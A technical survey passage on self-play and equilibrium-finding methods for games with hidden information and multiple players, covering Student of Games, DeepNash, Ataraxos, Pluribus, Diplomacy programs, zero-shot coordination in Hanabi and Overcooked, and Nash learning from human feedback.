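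*Student of Games* (2021, final version 2023) describes a program that can play games with and without hidden information. ReBeL always searches to a fixed depth. Student of Games starts with a small part of the game and alternates between running CFR on it and adding promising new positions, which it does much as AlphaZero does. When nothing is hidden, each public belief state is an ordinary position.

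During play, the program handles an unknown opponent with continual re-solving, the method used in DeepStack. It stores the probability of reaching the current situation with each hand it could hold, and the value from its last solution of each hand the opponent could hold. It then searches for a new strategy that gives none of the opponent's hands a higher value than before.

If the program re-solves $D$ times in a game, the theorem bounds its exploitability by

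$$(5D+2)\left(F\varepsilon + NU\sqrt{A/T}\right).$$

Here $\varepsilon$ is the largest error of the value network, $F$ the total number of points where the searches stop, $N$ the largest number of information sets inside any search, $U$ the range of payoffs, $A$ the largest number of actions at a decision, and $T$ the number of CFR iterations. The theorem assumes a two-player zero-sum game and a search that never discards a position it has added. More iterations shrink only the second term, so accurate play also requires an accurate network.

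Student of Games played chess and Go well, though it was weaker than AlphaZero in Go. It also beat Slumbot, the strongest openly available program for no-limit hold'em, and the best existing program for Scotland Yard, a board game in which detectives hunt a player whose position is usually hidden.

ReBeL and Student of Games both have to keep track of every hand a player might hold. Texas hold'em has 1,326 possible hands. Stratego, a board game in which each player secretly arranges 40 pieces, has more than $10^{33}$ possible arrangements, which is too many to list.

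### Why the last iterate cycles

Methods that avoid listing the possibilities usually learn from sampled games, as neural fictitious self-play does, and then have to keep track of the average strategy. In *From Poincaré Recurrence to Convergence in Imperfect Information Games*, Perolat, Munos and colleagues (2020) note that in Leduc poker the two memories of neural fictitious self-play held about 600 and 2,000 times as many entries as the game has information sets. Keeping only the latest network would be simpler, but under most learning rules the latest strategy does not converge.

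Mertikopoulos, Papadimitriou and Piliouras (2017), in *Cycles in adversarial regularized learning*, proved this for a family of no-regret rules that includes exponential weights. In continuous time, exponential weights changes the row player's probabilities at the rate

$$\dot x_i = x_i\left[(Ay)_i - x^\top A y\right],$$

so options that earn more than average gain probability. The column player's rule is the same with the signs of the payoffs reversed. Let $(x^*, y^*)$ be an equilibrium at which both players use all their options, and measure the distance to it by

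$$K = \sum_i x^*_i \ln\frac{x^*_i}{x_i} + \sum_j y^*_j \ln\frac{y^*_j}{y_j}.$$

Each sum is a Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far one probability distribution is from another, which is zero only if the two are equal. Differentiating and substituting the rule gives

$$\dot K = x^\top A y^* - x^{*\top} A y .$$

The row player's expected payoff is $v$, the value of the game, for every row against $y^*$ and for every column against $x^*$. Both terms therefore equal $v$, so the distance $K$ never changes, and players who do not start at the equilibrium never reach it.

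If the row player in Matching Pennies starts by playing heads 80% of the time and the column player starts at 50%, their strategies cycle around the equilibrium forever. Whenever the row player's probability of heads passes through 50%, the column player's is exactly 80% or 20%. Their average strategies still converge to the equilibrium.

Mertikopoulos and colleagues showed that if some equilibrium uses every option, almost every starting point leads to a path that keeps returning arbitrarily close to where it began. Otherwise, the players gradually drop the options that no equilibrium uses and keep moving among the rest. They are sure to settle only if the game's only equilibrium is pure. The proof is for continuous time. Perolat and colleagues note that when play happens in separate rounds, the strategies can even move away from the equilibrium.

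### Pulling strategies towards a reference

Perolat and colleagues make the last iterate converge by changing the payoffs. Each player has a reference strategy, $\mu$ for the row player, and pays a penalty for moving away from it. The row player's payoff from option $i$ becomes

$$(Ay)_i - \eta \ln \frac{x_i}{\mu_i},$$

where $\eta$ sets the strength of the penalty. An option that the player uses twice as often as the reference does costs $0.69\eta$, and an option that the player uses half as often earns the same amount as a bonus. Whatever one player pays, the other receives, so the game remains zero-sum.

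With the penalty, the distance $K$ to the equilibrium of the *modified* game satisfies $\dot K \leq -\eta K$, so it shrinks at least as fast as $e^{-\eta t}$. A stronger penalty speeds up convergence but moves this equilibrium further from the original one. With a uniform reference, the penalty is equivalent to the preference for randomness in smooth fictitious play, so the players settle at the same shifted points. In the rock-paper-scissors game where a win with rock has payoff 2, they play rock more often than in the original equilibrium, and a stronger penalty widens the gap.

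To remove the shift, the players make their current strategies the new reference once they have settled, then start again. With $\eta = 0.1$, the second stage in this example ends within half a percentage point of the equilibrium, which is 25% rock, 50% paper and 25% scissors. With $\eta = 1$, it ends at about 35%, 46% and 19%, so the players need more stages, though the guaranteed speed within each stage is ten times higher.

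Every stage brings the players closer to the original equilibrium, unless they are already there. Perolat and colleagues proved that the sequence converges to a Nash equilibrium in a class of games that includes all two-player zero-sum games, with or without hidden information, provided that every equilibrium gives every action a positive probability. They conjecture that this last condition is unnecessary. It is strong, since good poker players never fold an unbeatable hand. The theorem also assumes that the players solve each modified game exactly.

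Perolat and colleagues' neural version reached a sum of possible gains of 0.10 in Leduc poker, compared with the 0.12 they report as neural fictitious self-play's best result. To reach 0.10, they gradually weakened the penalty rather than moving the reference, but training sometimes diverged when the penalty became too weak.

### DeepNash

DeepNash applied regularised Nash dynamics, the method with a moving reference, to Stratego, where players move their pieces towards the enemy's flag and a piece's type stays hidden until it fights. Games often last hundreds of moves. DeepNash trained one network by self-play on the modified rewards, replacing the reference from time to time, and did not use search.

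DeepMind (2022) reported that DeepNash reached an all-time top-three ranking on Gravon, a Stratego website, and stated that its play converges to a Nash equilibrium. The convergence theorem does not prove this for a network trained on sampled games, and nobody can compute exploitability in Stratego to check the claim.

The ranking is also weaker evidence of DeepNash's strength than it seems. According to *Scalable Decision Making for Games of Imperfect Information* (Sokota, Vinitsky and colleagues, 2025), most strong players had left Gravon by 2022. DeepNash won 42 of its 50 games there, but its opponents did not know they were facing a program with a fixed strategy, so they had no reason to look for weaknesses. At the 2023 Stratego World Championship, DeepNash won 19 demonstration games and lost 9, and it lost most of its games against the highest-ranked players.

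### Magnetic mirror descent

Sokota, D'Orazio and colleagues (2022), in *A Unified Approach to Reinforcement Learning, Quantal Response Equilibria*, introduced a simpler method, magnetic mirror descent. At each information set, the player chooses the next strategy $\pi_{t+1}$ by maximising

$$\sum_a \pi(a)\left[q(a) - \alpha \ln\frac{\pi(a)}{\rho(a)} - \frac{1}{\eta}\ln\frac{\pi(a)}{\pi_t(a)}\right],$$

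where $q(a)$ is the estimated payoff of action $a$. Each logarithm, averaged over the actions, is a Kullback–Leibler divergence. The middle term pulls the strategy towards a fixed reference $\rho$, called the magnet, and the last term keeps it close to the current strategy $\pi_t$. Here $\eta$ is a step size instead of a penalty. The solution is

$$\pi_{t+1}(a) \propto \left[\pi_t(a)\,\rho(a)^{\alpha\eta}\,e^{\eta q(a)}\right]^{1/(1+\alpha\eta)} .$$

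With a uniform magnet and $\alpha\eta = 0.25$, a player who uses one of two actions with equal payoffs 80% of the time will use it 75% of the time after the next update. Without the magnet, the player would keep using it 80% of the time.

The last iterate converges linearly, so each step reduces the error by at least a constant factor. It converges to the shifted equilibrium of the modified game, which is a quantal response equilibrium, where players use better actions more often but sometimes use worse ones. *NashDreamer* (2026) notes that exploitability therefore cannot fall to zero, whereas regularised Nash dynamics converges to a true equilibrium in theory. In practice, users weaken the pull during training to reduce the shift.

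Policy-gradient methods, which play games and make each action more or less likely depending on how well it did, have a weaker guarantee. Liu, Farina and Ozdaglar (2024), in *A Policy-Gradient Approach to Solving Imperfect-Information Games with Best-Iterate Convergence*, gave the first proof that such a method approaches a regularised equilibrium in self-play. Best-iterate convergence means that some strategy produced during training is close to the equilibrium, but the last one may not be.

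Some variants of regret matching, the rule inside CFR, have last iterates that converge linearly. *Why Last-Iterate Scale-Invariant Regret Matching Converges Linearly?* (2026) and *Linear Last-Iterate Convergence of Single-Call Scale-Invariant Regret Matching* (2026) cover these variants.

### The 2025 comparison

Magnetic mirror descent increases the expected payoff, keeps the strategy random and limits the size of each update. Standard policy-gradient algorithms do the same. The most widely used is proximal policy optimisation (PPO), which limits how far one update can change an action's probability and adds a bonus for randomness. Rudolph and colleagues therefore suspected that PPO had done badly in earlier comparisons because researchers had tuned it poorly, in particular by giving it too small a randomness bonus.

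They tested seven algorithms: PPO, the related PPG, magnetic mirror descent, regularised Nash dynamics, neural fictitious self-play, policy-space response oracles (PSRO, the neural double oracle method) and ESCHER, a neural version of CFR. The five games were Liar's Dice with two five-sided dice per player, two versions of noughts and crosses, and two versions of the connection game Hex on a 3 × 3 board. In the four board games, players cannot see their opponent's moves. A player who tries to take an occupied space tries again in one version and loses the turn in the other. The games have between 6 million and 27 million information sets, thousands of times as many as Leduc poker.

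For each algorithm and game, Rudolph and colleagues ran 50 random settings three times each, then reran the best five ten times each with new random seeds. The reruns prevent a setting from looking good merely because it was lucky in the first round. In total there were 5,250 tuning runs and 1,750 evaluation runs, each lasting 10 million steps.

PPO, PPG and magnetic mirror descent had the lowest exploitability overall and were about equally good. Neural fictitious self-play and regularised Nash dynamics matched or nearly matched them in a few cases but usually did worse. PSRO did poorly in most games, though it found an equilibrium in some runs of one version of Hex. ESCHER was not competitive in any game. Matches between the trained programs gave a similar ranking.

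Rudolph and colleagues stress that this does not prove that policy gradients are better in general. Four of their five games are very similar, and they tested only one representative each of fictitious play, double oracle and CFR, although dozens of variants exist. All the algorithms still seemed to be improving after 10 million steps, so a longer test might change the order. They had predicted the outcome before tuning the methods they expected to lose, and they published every run so that others could check the tuning. The search for settings favoured the three policy-gradient methods in one respect, because it began from default values and their default strength for the randomness bonus came from earlier work that had shown it to be effective in such games.

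Later work has mostly built on the result. *GAE Falls Short in Imperfect-Information Self-Play Reinforcement Learning* (2026) changes how PPO estimates the quality of each move. In games of this size, the new method had more than 15% lower exploitability than PPO and magnetic mirror descent, and used about 5% more computation.

*FootsiesGym* (2026) and *Data-Augmented Game Starts for Accelerating Self-Play Exploration in Imperfect Information Games* (2026) both change the magnet, pulling the strategy towards a running average of the network's past weights instead of towards uniform play. *FootsiesGym* reports that this does better than the randomness bonus on standard benchmarks. The method brings back a form of averaging that needs only one extra copy of the network, but averaging weights does not produce the average strategy in fictitious play's theorem.

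Some researchers still use fictitious play. *BluffJAX* (2026), a collection of bluffing games for testing algorithms, cites the danger of cycling and uses neural fictitious self-play, with PPO as the best-response learner, for its larger games.

### Ataraxos

Sokota and Vinitsky, who both worked on the 2025 comparison, used the same approach to build Ataraxos, a Stratego program that combines self-play with search. Its training starts with large updates and a strong pull towards randomness, then gradually reduces both. If the updates are too large relative to the pull, the strategies start to cycle. When the designers weakened the pull too quickly, the program improved fast at first, but its play lost its randomness, which stopped further progress and often made the program easy to exploit.

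Ataraxos uses a second network, trained on self-play games, to predict the opponent's hidden pieces, so it can search without listing the possible arrangements. Before each move, the program samples likely arrangements, plays out each candidate move from them with its main network moving for both sides, and averages the estimated results. It then updates its move probabilities for that decision with one step of magnetic mirror descent and samples a move from them.

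Adding search raised the program's Elo rating from 2,095 to 2,218, which corresponds to winning about two thirds of games against the version without search. When the designers removed the term that keeps the search's probabilities close to the network's own, the rating fell to 1,733 because the search overfitted to the way its own network plays, which other opponents do not share. The search assumes that the opponent plays like the network, so no theorem comparable to ReBeL's covers it.

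In 2025 Ataraxos played 20 games against Pim Niemeijer, a four-time world champion, winning 15, losing 1 and drawing 4. Niemeijer knew that the program would not adapt, had three weeks to look for weaknesses, and earned a bonus for every win or draw. These conditions make the match a better test of exploitability than DeepNash's anonymous games, though a person with 20 games is a much weaker adversary than the programs trained to beat KataGo. At that year's world championship, Ataraxos won 38 demonstration games and lost 2.

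Training Ataraxos cost less than $8,000 at 2025 prices and took about a thirtieth as many self-play games as training DeepNash. Sokota and colleagues estimate that DeepNash's training would have cost $3 million to $4.5 million. They could not arrange a match between the two systems because DeepMind told them that DeepNash's code no longer works.

The same techniques worked in Barrage Stratego, a faster version with eight pieces per player. Without search, the program beat three of the four top-ranked players over 50 games each, though it beat Niemeijer by only 26 wins to 21. With search, it won a second series against Niemeijer 31 to 14, even though he had already seen how it arranged its pieces.

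*Superhuman AI for Generals.io Using Self-Play Reinforcement Learning* (Straka, Lisý and Schmid, 2026) describes a program that does not use search. Generals.io is an online strategy game in which players see only the area near their own territory. Straka and colleagues trained a network by policy-gradient self-play for seven days on four graphics processors, rewarding it only for winning. The program came first in all ten weekly rankings during two months on the game's public ladder, and beat the two strongest human players by 189 games to 67 and 32 to 18. A running average of the network's weights consistently played better than the latest weights, so the program used the average in play.

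## More than two players and partly shared interests

Stratego, Go and heads-up poker are two-player zero-sum games, so an equilibrium strategy earns at least the game's value against any opponent. Six-player poker is also zero-sum, because some players win the chips that others lose, but this property is almost no help when there are more than two players.

### The dummy player

Adding a third player who has only one option, and whose payoff is minus the sum of the other two players' payoffs, turns any two-player game into a zero-sum game. This dummy player doesn't change the others' incentives, so the equilibria stay the same. Fictitious play cycles forever in Shapley's game, so it also cycles forever in the three-player zero-sum version, where the dummy loses 1 whenever one of the other players wins.

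The same trick turns any game with $n$ players into a zero-sum game with $n+1$, so the zero-sum property cannot make equilibria easier to find or learn once there are three players. *Superhuman AI for Multiplayer Poker* (Brown and Sandholm, 2019) uses this argument to show that finding an equilibrium in a three-player zero-sum game is at least as hard as finding one in a general two-player game, for which nobody knows an efficient algorithm.

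### Equilibria that do not fit together

Suppose three players each choose left or right. If all three choose the same side, nobody pays anything. Otherwise, the odd one out pays 1 to each of the others. "Everyone chooses left" and "everyone chooses right" are both equilibria, because a player who switches alone loses 2. If player 1 expects the left equilibrium while players 2 and 3 expect the right one, player 1 loses 2, although all three are playing equilibrium strategies. This cannot happen in a two-player zero-sum game, where equilibrium strategies are interchangeable.

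Players 2 and 3 can also do this on purpose. When everyone chooses left, neither gains by switching alone, but each earns 1 if they switch together.

Randomising does not protect player 1 either. If all three players toss their own fair coins, they are at another equilibrium and each earns 0 on average. But if players 2 and 3 secretly share one coin, they always match each other. Whatever strategy player 1 uses, it then matches them only half the time and loses 1 per round on average.

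Brown and Sandholm give the example of the Lemonade Stand Game, in which each player picks a point on a ring and wants to be as far as possible from the others. Three players at 12, 4 and 8 on a clock face are in equilibrium, as are players at 1, 5 and 9, or at 10, 2 and 6. If each player computes an equilibrium separately, they may choose 12, 5 and 6, which puts two of them side by side.

### Guarantees that survive

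Facebook AI notes in its announcement of a six-player poker program that an equilibrium strategy still protects a team in a zero-sum game between two teams. Brown and Sandholm explain that Dota 2, with five players a side, counts as a two-player game because teammates share a goal and can communicate without limit. The left-right game also becomes a two-player zero-sum game if players 2 and 3 are treated as one player with a shared coin. Its value to player 1 is then −1, which player 1 can guarantee by tossing a coin, but this is worse than the 0 that player 1 earns at the equilibria of the three-player game.

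Researchers can also aim for a coarse correlated equilibrium, the weaker target that no-regret players approach in any game. *Multi-Agent Training beyond Zero-Sum with Correlated Equilibrium Meta-Solvers* (2021) describes JPSRO, a version of policy-space response oracles that does this. It computes one joint distribution over combinations of the players' stored strategies instead of a separate mixture for each player.

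A joint distribution over players' actions can correlate their choices, which independent mixtures cannot do. In a game where two players earn either 2 and 1 or 1 and 2 if they choose different options, and nothing if they choose the same one, the mixed equilibrium gives each player 2/3 on average. A joint distribution that puts half its weight on each of the two outcomes where their choices differ gives each player 1.5 on average.

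The double oracle argument also applies to JPSRO, which stops when the joint distribution is a coarse correlated equilibrium of the full game. The argument requires exact best responses, which the experiments used to isolate the effect of the weighting rule. JPSRO converged quickly in three-player Kuhn poker and found the best achievable value in Sheriff, a two-player negotiation game.

These games are tiny. Players also need a common signal, such as a traffic light, to play most correlated equilibria, and a player who meets strangers has none. A correlated equilibrium gives no protection against opponents who do not follow it.

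### Pluribus

Brown and Sandholm doubted that any equilibrium concept was the right goal for six-player no-limit Texas hold'em and aimed instead for a program that would consistently beat elite professionals. Their program, Pluribus, first computed a strategy for the whole game by playing against copies of itself, without human data. It used a version of counterfactual regret minimisation (CFR) that samples hands and updates one player at a time.

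The players start by acting at random, so the first iterations are a poor guide to good play. Pluribus therefore gave iteration $t$ a weight of $t$ during the early part of training. This cuts the first iteration's share of the regret totals after $T$ iterations from $1/T$ to $2/(T(T+1))$, or from 1% to 0.02% when $T = 100$. The program also grouped similar hands and considered between one and 14 bet sizes at each decision. The computation took eight days on one 64-core server, which would have cost about $144 to rent.

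During play, Pluribus relied on this strategy mainly in the first of the four betting rounds. In later rounds, it searched for a more detailed strategy for the current situation. Where the search stopped, each player could choose among four ways to continue: the precomputed strategy, or one of three versions of it that folded, called or raised more often. This makes the search less likely to settle on a predictable strategy, because the simulated opponents can change their play to exploit it.

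Pluribus played two kinds of match, each for 10,000 hands. The human players had all won more than $1 million at poker.

| Format | Pluribus's winnings, in thousandths of a big blind per hand | Standard error |
|---|---|---|
| One copy of Pluribus against five professionals, drawn from a pool of 13 | 48 | 25 |
| Five copies of Pluribus against one professional (two people, 5,000 hands each) | 32 | 15 |

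These figures include a correction that removes some of the luck. Brown and Sandholm calculated that a program with no advantage would have a 2.8% chance of doing this well in the first format and a 1.4% chance in the second. The professionals kept the same aliases throughout the first match, so they could study Pluribus's habits. They were also competing with one another for shares of $50,000, so the match did not test how Pluribus would do against players who cooperated against it.

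Brown and Sandholm state that their algorithms are not guaranteed to reach a Nash equilibrium outside two-player zero-sum games. In any finite game, CFR guarantees that regret per iteration goes to zero and that players stop using actions that are always worse than some other action. Neither property is enough to explain Pluribus's win over professionals, so the evidence of its strength is the match result.

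### Diplomacy from scratch

Bakhtin, Brown and colleagues (2022), in *Human-level play in the game of Diplomacy*, suggest that self-play succeeded in poker because players have few opportunities to cooperate. In Diplomacy, players can hardly win without cooperating. Seven players compete for 34 supply centres on a map of Europe, and a player who controls 18 wins. All players write orders for their units and reveal them at the same time. A unit can support another player's attack, but only if the support order exactly matches the attack. In the "no-press" version, players cannot send messages, so they have to signal their intentions through their moves.

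In *No-Press Diplomacy from Scratch*, Bakhtin, Wu and colleagues (2021) trained a program called DORA by self-play alone. A player often has more than $10^{20}$ legal combinations of orders in a turn, so a network proposes a short list for each player. The program approximates an equilibrium among the listed combinations by regret matching, using a second network to value the positions they lead to. It then uses a method based on the double oracle algorithm to search for better replies by changing the orders of a few neighbouring units. Both networks train on the results.

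DORA first learned a two-player version, France against Austria, which is zero-sum. It played 26 games against leading human players of this version and averaged 87% of the points, or 78% after correcting for luck. Like the Go programs, it was superhuman but exploitable. An opponent trained to beat it won 90.5% of games.

The results were different in the seven-player version. Bakhtin and colleagues placed one copy of a program among six copies of another, so a program as good as its opponents would average 14.3%. SearchBot, an earlier program, searches with networks trained on human games. The "human-started" program used DORA's training method but began with networks trained on human games and kept using the original human-trained network to propose orders.

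| Single player | Six opponents | Single player's average score |
|---|---|---|
| DORA | SearchBot | 11.0% |
| SearchBot | DORA | 1.1% |
| DORA | DORA from another training run | 7.5% |
| DORA from the other run | DORA | 3.2% |
| Human-started | SearchBot | 36.3% |
| Human-started | DORA | 3.2% |

A simple difference in strength cannot explain these results, because a single player did badly in most of these groups, even when the other players came from another run of the same program. Bakhtin and colleagues conclude that separate runs probably reach different equilibria. Two players who want to attack a third must agree on who attacks and who supports. As in the left-right game, either arrangement may be stable once everyone expects it, but a player who expects the wrong one issues orders that fail.

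### Anchoring self-play to human play

To play well with people, a program needs to find the equilibrium that people use, or something near it. Copying human games is not enough, because programs that only imitate are usually weaker than the people they copy. *Modeling Strong and Human-Like Gameplay with KL-Regularized Search* (Jacob, Wu and colleagues, 2021) combines imitation with search in a method called piKL. Each simulated player maximises its payoff minus $\lambda$ times the Kullback–Leibler divergence of its strategy from an imitation network's strategy, called the anchor.

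DeepNash used the same kind of penalty for Stratego but kept replacing its reference strategy. piKL keeps its reference strategy fixed because the penalty is meant to keep play close to it.

The version that Bakhtin, Brown and colleagues describe is a form of smooth fictitious play. Let $\tau(a)$ be the probability that the anchor gives to action $a$, and $Q_{t-1}(a)$ the average payoff of $a$ against the other players' average strategies so far. In iteration $t$, each player computes a reply $\beta_t$ and adds it to its own average $\pi$:

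$$\beta_t(a) \propto \tau(a)\,e^{Q_{t-1}(a)/\lambda}, \qquad \pi_t = \frac{t-1}{t}\,\pi_{t-1} + \frac{1}{t}\,\beta_t .$$

If every action had the same $\tau$, this would be the softmax reply of ordinary smooth fictitious play. When $\tau$ comes from human data, the players adopt an action that people rarely choose only if its payoff is noticeably higher. Suppose people choose one order 90% of the time and another 10%, and the rarer order's payoff is 0.02 higher. The reply then uses the rarer order 12% of the time with $\lambda = 0.1$, 45% of the time with $\lambda = 0.01$, and almost always with $\lambda = 0.001$.

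Jacob and colleagues proved that, in games with any number of players, the average strategy's divergence from the anchor is at most about $D/\lambda$ in the long run, where $D$ bounds the payoffs. In two-player zero-sum games, the average strategy also approaches a Nash equilibrium, with an error proportional to $\lambda$. Only the first result applies to Diplomacy, so the theory guarantees that the program's play stays recognisably human but not that it plays well.

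In experiments on Diplomacy, search with a moderate penalty ($\lambda = 0.1$) predicted human orders as accurately as the imitation network and scored 1.4 times as much against copies of that network. Search with a weak penalty ($\lambda = 0.001$) did better on both measures than search without one. DORA's most likely order matched the human's only 29% of the time.

In *Mastering the Game of No-Press Diplomacy via Human-Regularized Reinforcement Learning and Planning*, Bakhtin, Wu and colleagues (2022) then put piKL inside DORA's self-play to train a program called Diplodocus. The simulated players draw $\lambda$ at random to represent people who follow convention to different degrees. During a game, Diplodocus assumes that the others play this way but uses a small $\lambda$ for its own moves.

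They tested two versions of Diplodocus, DORA and a program trained as an approximate best response to the imitation network. The tournament had 200 games and 62 human participants, with one program and six people in each game. Each program played 50 games. The ranks are among the 43 participants, human or program, with at least five games:

| Program | Average score | Rank by Elo |
|---|---|---|
| Diplodocus, stronger anchoring in training | 27% | 1 |
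| Diplodocus, weaker anchoring in training | 26% | 3 |
| Best response to the imitation network | 23% | 6 |
| DORA | 13% | 32 |

The standard errors are three to four percentage points, so Bakhtin and colleagues do not claim that Diplodocus is better than the best humans, or clearly better than the simple best response. The difference between these three programs and DORA is much larger, which suggests that using human data at all mattered more than how the programs used it.

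Cicero, the program in *Human-level play in the game of Diplomacy*, plays the full game, in which players negotiate in private messages. A language model trained on 40,408 human games with messages writes Cicero's messages, and a planning module chooses the moves they should promote. The planning module runs piKL with an anchor that depends on the conversation. If another player promises to retreat, the anchor makes a retreat more likely, but piKL still accounts for whether that player would gain by breaking the promise. Cicero then picks a strong reply to the moves piKL predicts. Self-play with a fixed human anchor trained the network that values positions.

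Cicero played 40 games in an anonymous online league in 2022. Its average score was 25.8%, compared with 12.4% for its 82 opponents, and it ranked in the top 10% of participants who played more than one game. The organisers did not tell opponents they were facing a program, and turns lasted only five minutes. Bakhtin and colleagues suspect that the time pressure helped Cicero's occasional contradictory messages go unnoticed.

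### Cooperating with strangers

When all players receive the same payoff, fictitious play always converges to an equilibrium. But there may be many equilibria, and players who trained separately may have reached different ones.

Hu, Lerer and colleagues (2020), in *"Other-Play" for Zero-Shot Coordination*, describe a game in which two strangers each pull one of ten levers. They score 1 if they both choose the same one of the first nine levers, and 0.9 if they both choose the tenth. Self-play settles on one of the nine and scores 1 with its training partner. But nothing distinguishes those nine levers, so separately trained players match only a ninth of the time and average 0.11. Strangers should pull the tenth lever, which self-play never chooses.

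Hu and colleagues propose a method called other-play, which trains the program to maximise its average score with a copy of itself whose labels have been shuffled at random by one of the game's symmetries. The designer lists these symmetries, which are relabellings that leave the rules unchanged, such as swapping two of the nine identical levers. Choosing a particular lever among the nine then earns only 0.11 on average, even in training, while the tenth lever still earns 0.9. Hu and colleagues proved that if one player uses other-play, the partner can do no better than to use it too.

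They tested it in Hanabi, a cooperative card game with a maximum score of 25. Players see everyone's cards except their own and have to play cards in the right order, using a limited supply of hints. Swapping the card colours leaves the game unchanged. Hu and colleagues trained 12 players with each method, varying the network design and the random starting point, and then paired them up:

| Training method | Score with its training partner | Score with the other 11 players |
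|---|---|---|
| Self-play | 23.97 | 2.52 |
| Self-play with other-play | 23.93 | 15.32 |
| Self-play with an extra task (predicting which cards are playable) | 24.09 | 17.65 |
| Extra task and other-play | 24.06 | 22.07 |

Players trained by self-play had developed private codes. One player used a certain colour hint to mean "discard your first card", but a player from another run read it as "play your second card". Hu and colleagues also tried training against a population and k-level reasoning, a form of repeated best response, but neither led to good scores when players from separate runs were paired.

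Twenty members of a board game club then played one game with each of two programs. They averaged 15.75 with the other-play program and 9.15 with a strong self-play program. The self-play program had scored 20.99 with copies from other runs that differed only in the random starting point, so a program that does well with such copies may not do well with people.

Other-play can handle only the symmetries that the designer lists, and players can still invent codes that the symmetries don't break. *Off-Belief Learning* (2021) describes a method that prevents such codes by training players to interpret a partner's past moves as if a fixed reference strategy had produced them. In three-player Hanabi, other-play scored 23.98 with its training partners and 17.36 with players from other runs. The basic version of off-belief learning scored 20.52 with its training partners, because it gave up some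 of the points that private codes can earn, but it scored almost the same, 20.41, with players from other runs.

### Coordination in 2026

Until recently, these remedies did poorly in newer games. In Overcooked V2, players have to cook and deliver dishes together in a shared kitchen. Chirra, Nakahashi and colleagues (2026), in *Coding Agents Are Zero-Shot Coordinators*, compared published methods with a different approach, in which a language model writes the player as a computer program. In each run, the model has two hours to write, test and revise the program. It can test it only in self-play, but its instructions are to do well with partners that other runs have written. These are average scores over six kitchens:

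| Method | With its training partner | With players from other runs |
|---|---|---|
| Self-play | 171 | −17 |
| Other-play | 142 | 15 |
| Fictitious co-play | 58 | 16 |
| Programs written by GPT-6 Astra | 179 | 170 |
| Programs written by Claude Fable 5.1 | 185 | 176 |

Fictitious co-play trains a player against a stored population of self-play partners, including their early, less skilled versions. The resulting player did poorly here even with its own training partner.

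Separate runs of one language model share the same training data, so they may agree because they learned the same habits or had already seen the game. Chirra and colleagues found evidence against simple memorisation, since GPT-6 Astra could not name any of the six kitchens. Programs by different companies' models also worked well together, and the results held in two new kitchens that the researchers designed. It is still unclear how much the shared background contributes, though people who cooperate with strangers also rely on shared knowledge. When Chirra and colleagues asked instead for the highest self-play score, the stronger models wrote programs that did better in self-play but lost more when paired with strangers.

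In Hanabi, standard training can produce agents that play almost as well with partners from separate runs as with their training partners. A policy-gradient method with a large bonus for randomness scored 24.48 with its training partner and 24.43 with partners from other runs. But it scored only 4.41 with the Will-Hanabi bot, a program that follows a set of conventions popular among human players. Agents can therefore play well with others trained by the same algorithm and still fail with different partners. *Is Inter-Seed Cross-Play Enough?* (2026) examines this problem in Yokai, another cooperative card game, by pairing other-play agents with different network designs and training details.

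People often agree on conventions before a game, and a program can do the same if it has the conventions in a usable form. *Human-AI Coordination via Human-Regularized Search and Learning* (2022) took them from human games. It used piKL to model Hanabi players of different skill, then trained a partner for them that stays close to an imitation network. Chirra and colleagues instead gave language models a written description of the Will-Hanabi bot's conventions. Claude Fable 5.1's programs then scored 20.25 with the bot, close to the 21.05 the bot scores with a copy of itself.

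The written programs were still generally weaker than neural networks at Hanabi, so Chirra and colleagues combined the two. They trained a network by self-play and penalized it for departing from a written program's moves. With GPT-6 Astra's programs, the network scored 24.28 with its training partner, 24.14 across runs and 21.97 with the bot.

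## Self-play with language models, 2023–2026

After a language model has learned to predict text, developers usually train it further on people's judgments. In the standard method, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people compare pairs of answers to the same prompt, and a reward model learns from their choices to score answers. The language model then learns to write answers with high scores.

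Most reward models assume that the chance of preferring one answer to another depends only on the difference between their scores, as Elo ratings do for chess players. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) points out that this rules out cyclic preferences. If people prefer B to A, A to C and C to B, no set of scores is higher for the preferred answer in all three pairs.

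*Nash Learning from Human Feedback* (Munos, Valko and colleagues, 2023) replaces the score with a game. Two players each choose an answer, or a mixture of answers, and each player's payoff is the probability that a randomly chosen person prefers that player's answer. The two payoffs add up to 1, so subtracting 1/2 from each makes the game zero-sum without changing the incentives. Both players have the same options, so the value of the game is a 50% win rate. People therefore prefer an answer drawn from an equilibrium mixture at least half the time, whatever the alternative.

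### A circle of three answers

Munos and colleagues describe a population whose members are indifferent between most answers. Suppose that 30% of them always prefer B to A, 35% always prefer A to C, and 35% always prefer C to B. On every other pair, they choose at random. The table gives the share who prefer the row answer to the column answer:

| | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 50% | 35% | 67.5% |
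| B | 65% | 50% | 32.5% |
| C | 32.5% | 67.5% | 50% |

A reward model trained on equally many comparisons of each pair gives A the highest score, because A wins 51.25% of its comparisons with the other two. A language model that maximises this score always answers A, although 65% of people prefer B to A. If the shares of the three groups change slightly, to 36%, 32% and 32%, B gets the highest score and the language model always answers B.

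The equilibrium is to answer A 35% of the time, B 35% and C 30%, and every answer wins half its comparisons with this mixture. After the change in the population, the equilibrium shifts only to 32%, 32% and 36%. Munos and colleagues argue that this respects the diversity of people's preferences better than a single answer does. But the mixture is no more popular than always answering A, since each wins half its comparisons with the other. Its advantage is that no other strategy can win more than half its comparisons with it. It also picks answers at random rather than matching each group with the answer that group likes.

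How much this matters depends on how often real preferences are circular. Munos and colleagues note that researchers have long studied whether individuals have such preferences, and that a group can have them even when none of its members does.

### Nash-MD and its relatives

Fictitious play would solve this game, but storing and running all the earlier models takes a lot of memory and compute. Munos and colleagues instead use a penalty for moving away from a reference model $\mu$, as in the last-iterate methods for hidden-information games. With a penalty of strength $\tau$, the game has exactly one equilibrium. *Structure from Strategic Interaction & Uncertainty* (2026) identifies it as a quantal response equilibrium, so it differs from the original game's equilibrium.

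Their algorithm, Nash-MD (the letters stand for mirror descent), repeats two steps. It first blends the current model $\pi_t$ with the reference to get an opponent,

$$\pi_t^\mu(y) \propto \pi_t(y)^{1-\eta\tau}\,\mu(y)^{\eta\tau},$$

where $\eta$ is the step size. It then raises the probability of each answer $y$ according to how often people prefer it to the opponent's answers:

$$\pi_{t+1}(y) \propto \pi_t^\mu(y)\, e^{\eta P(y \succ \pi_t^\mu)} .$$

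Suppose the model in the example answers A 80% of the time and B and C 10% each, the reference is uniform, $\eta = 1$ and $\tau = 0.1$. People prefer B to the opponent's answers 59% of the time, A 50% and C 39%. After one update, the model answers A 77% of the time, B 13% and C 10%.

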